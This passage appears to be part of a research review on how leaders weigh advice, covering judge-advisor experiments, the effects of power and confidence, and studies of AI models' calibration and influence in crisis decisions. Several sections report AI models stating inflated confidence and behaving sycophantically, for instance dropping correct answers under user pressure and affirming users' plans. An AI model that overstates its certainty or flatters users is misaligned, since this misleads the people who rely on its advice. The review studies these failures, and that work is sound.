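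Disagreement also makes people look for more opinions. In Hütter and Ache's second experiment, participants could see as many further estimates as they liked, and they looked at about nine when the advice was distant and seven when it was close. They still underused these estimates, giving them a combined weight of 0.40 after distant advice, when treating each one as equal to their own would have required about 0.8. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that people give a set of other opinions about the same total weight whether it contains two, four or eight. This failing could be partly useful when the adviser is an AI model, because asking one model nine times does not produce nine independent opinions.

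### Why people discount advice

Psychologists have three main explanations for egocentric discounting:

- **Access to reasons.** People know why they gave their own estimate but not why the advisor gave theirs.
- **Anchoring.** The first number a person settles on holds the final answer near it, even if the number has little behind it.
- **Self-regard.** People believe they are better judges than others are.

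Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the problem is that leaders can't see the AI's reasons, explaining them should help. If the problem is anchoring, it matters whether a leader forms her view before or after seeing the advice. If leaders overrate themselves, they need to see their own track record.

In Schultze and Chen's experiment, the 83 students knew nearly as much about the basis for the advice as about the basis for their own estimates. They estimated annual rainfall in Asian cities from up to five imperfect measurements. A simulated colleague had up to five other measurements of equal precision, and the students saw how many the colleague had on each trial. They also knew that the colleague used measurements as an average participant would. When both had the same number, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.44, less than the 0.5 that equal weighting would give.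 Lack of access to an adviser's reasons therefore can't fully explain why people discount advice, although it may explain part of the larger gap in other experiments.

The most informative trials were those in which either the student or the colleague had no measurements. When the students had none, their first estimate was a blind guess. They should have given it no weight but gave it 0.11. When the colleague had none, the colleague picked a number at random, and the students still gave it a weight of 0.08, even though the instructions had made this clear. Recalling one's own reasons cannot explain the first result, because a blind guess has none, and self-regard cannot explain moving toward someone else's random number. Anchoring on whatever number is in view could explain both results, but so could inattention.

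*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* showed that people tend to average two strangers' estimates but often ignore advice about their own. Anchoring on a visible number does not explain this difference. The same experiment compared two other explanations, access to reasons and self-regard, and found neither adequate. Yaniv et al. compared people who could form an opinion before seeing others' estimates with people who could not. Those without an opinion were more accurate because they weighted the others' estimates more evenly. Having an opinion of one's own is evidently part of the problem, whatever the mechanism. A leader can hardly avoid having a view about a war, but she could ask to see several independent estimates before committing to one.

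### Power

Research on power gives more support to the self-regard explanation and also comes closest to the situation of leaders. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), begins with a study of 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgment and their power at work, including their say over pay and hiring. An average of four coworkers per participant rated how open that person was to advice. Coworkers rated people with more power as less open to advice, and those people's greater confidence in their own judgment statistically explained the link.

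However, the simple correlation between power and advice taking was weak (−0.09) and could easily be chance. It became significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. Coworkers also tended to describe people who took advice as good leaders, though they may just have rated colleagues they liked highly on everything.

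The second study measured behaviour directly. Sixty-three students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and then saw what they believed were another student's answers, but were actually the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, the students moved less than halfway toward these answers (a weight of 0.45), and those who felt more powerful moved less (a correlation of −0.33). Two further experiments manipulated how powerful participants felt and found the same effect. In the last, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

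Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, report much larger effects. They asked some students to write four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The students then estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advice. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.14 and the second 0.63. In another experiment, participants learned that their advisor was either in the top 5 percent of earlier performers or average. Participants who had written about lacking power ignored the average advisor on 31 percent of judgments and the top one on 7 percent. Those who had written about having power ignored the average advisor on 53 percent and the top one on 56 percent.

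Tost and colleagues argue that experts threaten powerful people's standing, which makes powerful people compete with them and become more confident. In their final experiment, encouraging powerful participants to feel cooperative made them give experts' advice more weight than novices' again. It is an open question whether a minister would feel such rivalry with software.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. Writing a few sentences changed the weight on advice by 0.49, three times the difference that Bailey and colleagues found between advisors whose descriptions suggested low and high quality. Journals have also retracted other papers by Gino, one of the three authors, over concerns about their data. See and colleagues' more modest results are safer to rely on, and they suggest that power reduces advice taking somewhat. All of these participants had far less power than a minister,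 and students who recall being in charge of a group project may not respond to advice as ministers do.

### Anxiety, difficulty and high stakes

Other features of a leader's situation increase reliance on advice. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) found that anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more, because anxiety lowered their self-confidence. They were also worse at distinguishing good advice from bad, and advisors with a conflict of interest from those without one.

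People also give advice more weight when questions are hard. In two studies by Gino and Moore (2007), which Løhre and Halkjelsvik summarise, the weight was about 0.4 on easy tasks and 0.52 to 0.54 on difficult ones. Gino also co-authored both the anxiety and difficulty papers. The difficulty finding is more secure than the anxiety finding because Schultze and Chen cite two later studies, by other researchers, in which people also relied more on advice when the task was hard.

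Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking on the Norwegian game show *Alle mot 1*, where the stakes are higher than a laboratory can afford. A contestant answers questions such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins a round by getting closer than the average of the viewers playing along. Three times per show, the contestant can ask for another estimate from family or friends, celebrities, or viewers in their home town. They then give a final answer, as in a judge-advisor experiment. The average pot in the last round was worth about a month's salary.

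The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, so on the whole they did not discount it. They adopted it outright 22 percent of the time and ignored it 12 percent of the time, roughly the reverse of the laboratory pattern. They also saved the advice for the rounds with the most money at stake, but the size of the final pot was unrelated to the weight they gave it. With only 39 final rounds to compare, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

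The high weight may therefore have causes other than the stakes. The tasks were strange and hard, the contestants decided when to ask for advice, and hundreds of thousands of people were watching. The advisors in the studio also usually explained their answers, but this does not seem to have mattered much. The home-town average came with no explanation and got a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.53 for family and friends, a difference that could be chance.

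The contestants' average error would have been about the same if they had ignored the advice, adopted it or averaged it with their own estimates. Contestants and advisors erred in the same direction on 80 percent of the questions, so combining their estimates could cancel very little of the error. The same applies to a minister and an AI model that rely on the same report.

### What to expect in a crisis

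A leader in an international crisis has great power, faces a hard problem, and is quite possibly frightened. The experiments suggest that power lowers the weight she gives to advice, while difficulty and fear raise it. None of the experiments combined these conditions, so they cannot predict the net effect.

In these experiments, power seems to affect advice-taking by raising confidence in one's own judgment, and anxiety by lowering it. A leader's confidence in her first estimate should therefore be a better predictor of how she treats the advice than her rank or the gravity of the situation. Her staff could ask how confident she is before showing her the model's answer.

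Power lowers the average weight people give to advice and anxiety raises it, but both appear to make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Tost and colleagues' powerful participants ignored experts as readily as they ignored average performers, and the anxious participants took bad advice along with good. A cabinet in a crisis could give advice an ordinary average weight of 0.4 while its confident members dismissed a sound forecast and its frightened members adopted a poor one. If these findings hold, encouraging all leaders to trust AI advice more, or less, would help some and harm others.

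### China and Germany

Most of this research used Western participants, and the few comparisons across cultures are hard to interpret. An earlier study found that Japanese students took more advice than French ones. Schultze and Chen object that its questions, such as what year Marilyn Monroe died, were harder for the Japanese students, and that people take more advice on hard questions. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of culture, but Schultze and Chen argue that the studies in that analysis differed in so many other ways that a real effect could have gone undetected.

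Their rainfall task avoids the problem because it requires no local knowledge. In their second study, 142 Chinese and 149 German students estimated rainfall in 12 unnamed regions. The students and the advisor each had three or six measurements to work from. The Chinese students gave the advice a weight of 0.44 and the Germans 0.37. This modest gap reflected a difference in strategy, as the Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the advice, while the Germans most often ignored the advice.

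Taking more advice did not mean distinguishing better between stronger and weaker advice. When the advisor had six measurements instead of three, the weight on advice should have risen by about 17 percentage points. It rose by 9 among the Germans and 5 among the Chinese. The German students also relied less on advice when they had more measurements of their own, but the Chinese students showed no sign of this. The Chinese participants were about five years younger on average, and students are a poor guide to how either country's officials behave. Even so, the study suggests that two governments with the same AI model may use it differently.

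### What these experiments leave out

In nearly all the experiments, participants estimate a number that the researchers already know or will soon learn. Participants know this and can reasonably expect someone to score their answers, whereas a minister deciding whether to offer talks cannot.

Participants also rarely have to defend their decisions. In 111 of Bailey and colleagues' 129 datasets, judge and advisor communicated only through a computer, and they met face to face in only two. A minister may have to explain her decision to a parliament or an inquiry. Fear of having to justify overruling the model would push her toward its advice, while fear of having to justify following it would push her away. The game show contestant has an audience, but nobody holds the contestant responsible for anyone else's losses.

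Finally, most experiments last under an hour, but the effects of advice can build up over time. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had students estimate distances between European capitals, some with advice and some without. Those who received advice, especially good advice, became more accurate in their first estimates on later questions, which they made before seeing any advice. After a minister has used an AI model for a year, her first estimates may also depend heavily on the model's earlier answers. Her measured weight of advice could then fall because she and the model already agree, even as its influence on her grows. If the model is consistently wrong in one direction, she may have learned that error too.

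## Experiments on how an advisor's confidence changes its influence

A judge who can't tell how accurate an advisor is can still tell how confident it sounds, and may treat that confidence as a sign of accuracy. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It is often sensible, because people's confidence and accuracy tend to go together, though sometimes only weakly. It misleads people when an advisor sounds surer than it should and nobody finds out, which could easily happen when an AI model forecasts an adversary's intentions.

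### The preference for overconfident advisors

In three experiments in Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each advisor had made.

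This happened even though the students got feedback on the advisors' performance. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the two advisors always favored the same outcome and were right on 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving 80 percent where the other gave 65. Suppose one advisor had said 75 percent every time and the other 90. Their Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, would be 0.19 and 0.21, so the calibrated advisor would do slightly better overall. But the overconfident advisor would score better on 18 of the 24 stocks, and would look better to anyone who judged case by case. A minister who sees only a handful of outcomes could easily prefer a moderately overconfident AI model to a calibrated one.

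### When accuracy is hidden

Sah and colleagues tested how an advisor's influence changes when people can learn how accurate the advisor is. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants then saw advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisors were on average 95 percent sure that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound range, and unconfident ones were 30 percent sure. Some advisors of each kind were always right, and the rest were always wrong. After each photograph, some participants were told how accurate the advisor had been, some were told nothing, and others could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy.

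The table shows the average weight of advice in the first two groups.

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisors | Unconfident advisors | Accurate advisors | Inaccurate advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With free feedback, participants followed accurate advisors much further than inaccurate ones, and the small advantage for confident advisors could be due to chance. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference, and participants moved an extra third of the way toward confident advisors. When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, confident advisors again had more influence than less confident ones (0.77 against 0.54).

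Confidence also discouraged checking. Out of five opportunities, participants bought feedback on confident advisors 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for unconfident ones. Leaders can often have their staff check parts of an AI model's strategic advice, such as claims about troop numbers or past crises, but these results suggest they would be least likely to do so when the model sounds most certain.

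Participants' opinions of an advisor poorly predicted how closely they followed its advice. Confident, accurate advisors received a credibility score of 3.54 from participants without feedback and 4.41 from participants who had seen that the advisors were accurate. Yet both groups moved about equally far toward the advice (0.89 and 0.84, respectively). A cabinet that says it is wary of an AI model may still be following the model's advice closely.

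These weights are far above the usual average of about 0.4, probably because the researchers told participants that the advisor had better information. The participants' response was also reasonable, since anyone who believes that an advisor is honest and calibrated should move most of the way toward a claim made with 95 percent confidence.

Confidence does harm when the advisor's accuracy doesn't justify it. In the port example, where the minister's own spread is 10 days, suppose a model's confidence raises the weight she gives its independent estimates from 0.60 to 0.93. If the model's spread is 5 days, her expected squared error falls slightly, from 25 to 22. If its spread is 20 days, her error rises from 160 to 346.

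### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

When an error comes to light, it damages a confident advisor's credibility more than an unconfident one's. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but when the transcript also showed that the witness had been wrong about when a thief left the victim's room, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

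In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, and switched to believing the unconfident one. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) conclude from similar experiments that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the person's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead.

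These findings suggest the following sequence:

1. The advisor expresses confidence, and a judge who knows little else about the advisor immediately gives the advice more weight.
2. The judge is less likely to check the advice.
3. If an error comes to light anyway, the judge compares it with the advisor's confidence and penalises a sure advisor more than an unsure one.

When nobody can verify the advice, an AI model that overstates its confidence about whether an adversary will back down gains influence without any later penalty.

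A minister's staff may be able to restore the penalty by asking the model questions with known answers, recording its confidence in each answer, and showing her the errors. In the second experiment, witnesses' mistakes about a side matter that people could check made them doubt testimony about the accident that they could not check. This approach would help only if the model is about as overconfident on the test questions as on the ones the minister cares about.

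### Statements and manner

The penalty also depends on how an advisor expresses confidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 online participants to choose a partner for guessing emotions from faces. Some participants read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates gave only background information about themselves. One stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other looked down and spoke timidly.

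At first, about 68 percent of each group chose the confident candidate. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The share choosing the confident candidate fell to 40 percent among those who had read the statements, but stayed at 67 percent among those who had watched the videos. Repeating the experiment with a different task gave nearly the same result.

Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that a posture makes no specific claim that could prove false. In a later experiment, overconfident body language did hurt candidates when it clearly referred to their performance. A chatbot's fluent, unhedged prose may work similarly, conveying certainty without committing to a figure, though the experiments did not test this. If so, asking an AI model for a number would give staff a specific claim to check later and count against the model if it proves wrong.

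### Firm advice about uncertain events

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that whether an advisor loses influence by admitting uncertainty depends on what the advisor is uncertain about. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of advisors who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked an advisor who gave uncertain advice over one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, which is that people disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably".

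*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed advice, rather than whether they liked the advisor, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most participants predicted sports results and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw an interval, such as a 75 percent chance of between 30 and 60 points. In the sports studies, the interval made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to use the forecast instead of their own. This effect is small, but it shows that stating uncertainty need not reduce influence. It did not depend on the quality of the advice, so an interval can make even a bad forecast slightly more persuasive.

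These results are compatible with Price and Stone's experiment, in which both advisors gave probabilities. Stating a probability does not seem to reduce an advisor's influence, but a more extreme probability still impresses people more than a moderate one.

Suppose an AI model recommends that the minister order a blockade and gives it a 70 percent chance of making the adversary back down. These experiments suggest that the firm recommendation would increase the model's influence and that the stated probability would not reduce it. An estimate of 85 percent would probably give the model even more influence. A failed blockade would be weak evidence against either estimate.

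An advisor can also have good reason to firmly recommend an option that will probably fail. A blockade with a 40 percent chance of success could deserve a firm recommendation if talks had only a 10 percent chance. The minister might take that firmness to mean the blockade will probably work, so the model should state the blockade's chance of success separately from its own confidence that a blockade is better than talks.

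Some people may resist the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to favour the overconfident advisor more. A thoughtful leader therefore can't assume that she resists the heuristic.

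### Three meanings of an AI model's confidence

A language model's confidence can mean three things. The first is an internal probability. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can measure the probability of the letter it chooses. The second is its stated confidence, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. The third is its tone, or how certain its wording sounds.

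A model's internal probability, its stated confidence and the tone of its prose can disagree. A model could choose "blockade" with an internal probability of 55 percent, state that it is 85 percent confident, and explain its choice without expressing any doubt. The minister normally sees only the explanation, plus the stated figure if she asks for it. Seeing the internal probability would not solve her problem, because it measures how likely the model is to produce certain words. That works well when the model picks one of four lettered answers, but it can word the same strategic plan in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the plan.

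*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information inside several models about whether their answers were correct. But the pattern of activity carrying this information was almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence (a similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean identical). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal information improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, but this requires access to the model's internal workings, which a government using a commercial service may not have.

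The weak models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) answered only 16 to 29 percent of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities.

Training may be part of why AI models sound overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie et al. that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while training models to earn a reward makes them overconfident. If the reward comes from human raters who rely on the confidence heuristic, those raters may be teaching models to sound too sure.

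### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do at several tasks, including answering trivia questions, forecasting American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying sketches. Both groups were overconfident, according to *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's report for Carnegie Mellon University. After the tasks, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. The researchers collected these data over two years from models that are now old.

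Newer models differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a minister who chooses a model for its accuracy can't assume that its confidence is trustworthy. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better.

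*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large difference in calibration between models from two leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right about 82 percent of the time, with stated confidence of about 98 percent. That confidence implies one wrong answer in 50, but almost one in five was wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

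*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether six leading models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, on a task about the ages of authors. Five showed no such difference or were more confident when wrong. Average confidence differed reliably from model to model, so the figure mostly reflected which model had answered. Staff could correct for constant overconfidence by reading 98 percent as 82, but that wouldn't fix this problem. A minister who consulted two such models and followed the more confident one would be following the model that usually gives higher numbers. The task is unusual, and the result may not hold for strategic questions.

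*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric and that people may trust a precise number too much, even when the model is well calibrated on average.

### What users conclude from AI answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal probabilities with readers' beliefs. In their first experiment, participants saw a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. These models are now outdated, but people's reactions to explanations have probably changed less than the models have.

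Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, but the participants' confidence scored only 59 to 60 percent. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information about errors contained in their internal probabilities.

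Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of them right. Participants may have overestimated accuracy partly because they expected more typical performance.

In the second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. The phrases strongly affected participants' confidence in the answers. Longer explanations also increased confidence, but did not make participants better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A minister who asks an AI model for a full briefing instead of a short answer may therefore trust the answer more without being better at judging whether it is right.

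Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Participants' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their answers were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model. A minister may have more options, such as consulting an expert or choosing a course that is easier to reverse.

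The AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not detectably change their confidence.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In five experiments, participants could decline to answer, but access to AI advice almost eliminated their willingness to do so, even though the advice was usually wrong. It also made them roughly two and a half times as confident. Rewarding accuracy led them to seek less advice, answer more accurately and decline somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. The participants were not leaders, and a later section covers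 experiments with cadets and executives that come closer to a minister's situation. Still, "we don't know" is often the correct answer to a question about an adversary's intentions, and a cabinet that stops giving it may also stop preparing for the possibility that the model is wrong.

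## Experiments on advice from algorithms and language models

People can also weigh the same advice differently when they believe an algorithm produced it. Psychologists call giving it more weight "algorithm appreciation" and giving it less weight "algorithm aversion". Many also use "algorithm aversion" more narrowly to mean abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The two meanings lead to different predictions about a minister who never finds out whether an AI model's advice was right.

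### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only the description of its source. In the first experiment, 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and estimated again. Some read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took the average. In two further experiments, participants forecast songs' ranks on the Billboard Hot 100 or predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date.

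| Task | Weight of advice labelled as an algorithm's | Weight of advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with one other participant as the human advisor | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers predicted the reverse. The algorithm label also made participants more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, participants' estimate of the chance that their answer was within ten pounds of the correct weight rose by 8.6 percentage points after the algorithm's advice and by 4.5 points after the same advice from other people.

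People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it far too little weight. In a later test, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. One person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 estimates should get nearly 1. Participants gave the human advice about 0.24 and the algorithm's about 0.34, so they underused the algorithm more. A minister could likewise trust a very accurate AI model more than any of her staff and still lose most of its benefit.

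The preference also shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Before ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, 403 participants in the third experiment chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88 percent chose the model, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's, so faith in their own judgment explains the drop better than distrust of algorithms does. If leaders behave similarly, they will give up their advisors' opinions for an AI model's more readily than they will give up their own. They may resist the model more than these participants did, since national security professionals in a fourth experiment, which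 the next section covers, heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people.

### Aversion after a visible error

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) seems to contradict these results. According to Logg and colleagues, its participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. Some first saw how the forecasters had performed, and those who saw the algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. They forgave human mistakes more readily. But participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The airline experiment reused materials from one of these conditions, so the two papers agree about what people do before they see an error.

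When nobody can check the advice, people may never see the model make a mistake. A minister may therefore keep her initial opinion of the model. That helps if the model is good, because she won't abandon it after one obvious mistake, but if the model is bad, nothing lowers the weight she gives it.

A leader will probably see the AI make other kinds of mistakes, such as misquoting a treaty or getting a troop number wrong. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw errors on the same task they were about to do, so the experiments don't show whether a factual slip would make her doubt a forecast about an adversary. The experiments on courtroom witnesses suggest it could.

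### Estimates from language models

An experiment in Japan comes closer to the minister's situation, because participants got advice from a language model and did not learn the correct answers until they had finished. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or another student. They gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and other students' advice 0.33, although the two were almost equally accurate (72.1 and 71.9 percent on the researchers' measure). The students' own first estimates were nearly as accurate, at 70 to 71 percent. If the errors were independent, a weight of about 0.5 would have been right for both sources, so the students gave slightly too much weight to ChatGPT and much too little to each other.

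People may expect an AI system to be especially good at recognising AI-written text, so the gap could be smaller on other questions. The gap also depends on which humans give the competing advice. In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students, who gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and earlier students' 0.32. The linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate than the others, though unlike the students, the linguists had earned nothing for accuracy.

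In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants gave an average weight of 0.38 to advice from an "enterprise AI", 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. These differences are small, and the enterprise AI ranked first under the paper's other method of estimating the weights. The ranking is also unreliable because everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks.

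In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions and found no significant difference between advice labelled as coming from an AI chatbot and advice labelled as coming from a human expert. A written justification made no significant difference either and, more worryingly, neither did the correctness of the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and reports that some studies find aversion, some appreciation and some neither, and that recent results increasingly point to no difference. The best guess is that the public treats a language model roughly like a human expert and gives its advice more weight than an ordinary person's.

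These weights apply only once people have seen the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, some rounds required participants to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They saw the forecast in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and 25 percent when it had ten, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants did not see it in any of the ten rounds. A model that a minister can reach only through a slow, secure terminal may have much less influence than the weights measured in experiments suggest.

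### From a single figure to a conversation

A statistical model's estimate is usually one number, and it does not depend on what the reader believes. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, they most often described mathematics or a calculation. A language model's output is prose, with reasons and replies to objections, and it depends on what the user has typed. A minister who mentions that she is leaning toward a blockade may get different advice from one who asks a neutral question.

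Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much a model's answers change under pressure. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini questions with known answers, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer. Without added instructions, the model's final answers were right 60 percent of the time. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 82 percent, and instructions to agree with the user lowered it to 9 percent. On a separate test without pressure, the model scored 53 or 54 percent in every condition, so the instructions had not changed the model's underlying knowledge.

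Conversation can also increase people's reliance on an AI system without making them better at spotting its mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared two ways of explaining an AI system's predictions, a dashboard and a chat interface. The chat interface improved users' understanding and raised their trust, but both groups relied on the system too much, and adding a language model to the conversation increased this overreliance. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have read an explanation think they understand more than they do.

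*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured a similar problem, using an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Breaking the system's advice into parts and explaining it in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 68 to 77 percent, but it also raised the share of incorrect advice they followed from 56 to 65 percent. The changes helped overall only because the system was usually right. With a system that was right half the time, they would add almost as many mistakes as correct decisions, and a model forecasting an adversary's intentions may be no more accurate than that.

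Readers can miss poor quality in a fluent answer. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants could not tell AI-generated medical answers from doctors' and rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

Text can influence people in ways that weight of advice does not measure. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a staff retreat, and showed about half of them a ChatGPT plan for two of the four events. Three steps had been secretly deleted from each ChatGPT plan. A quarter of the plans written with advice were more than 80 percent similar to ChatGPT's. Plans written with advice covered more of the necessary steps overall than those written without it (56 percent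 against 44), but people who relied on the advice failed to check it thoroughly and missed important omissions. If a model's blockade plan doesn't mention neutral shipping, a minister who adopts it has no figure to disagree with and may never consider the issue.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote their own advice about it. Their writing resembled the messages they had received more closely than it resembled messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. A minister's memo to her cabinet could similarly contain a model's wording and ideas, and her colleagues might assume they were hers.

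### Trust ratings and actual influence

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why we can't measure an AI model's influence by asking leaders how much they trust it. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

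Participants rated the AI advisors as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They also rated the AI advisors as more sycophantic, and in the chat logs 87 percent of the AI advisors affirmed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47 percent of the human advisors. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly between groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

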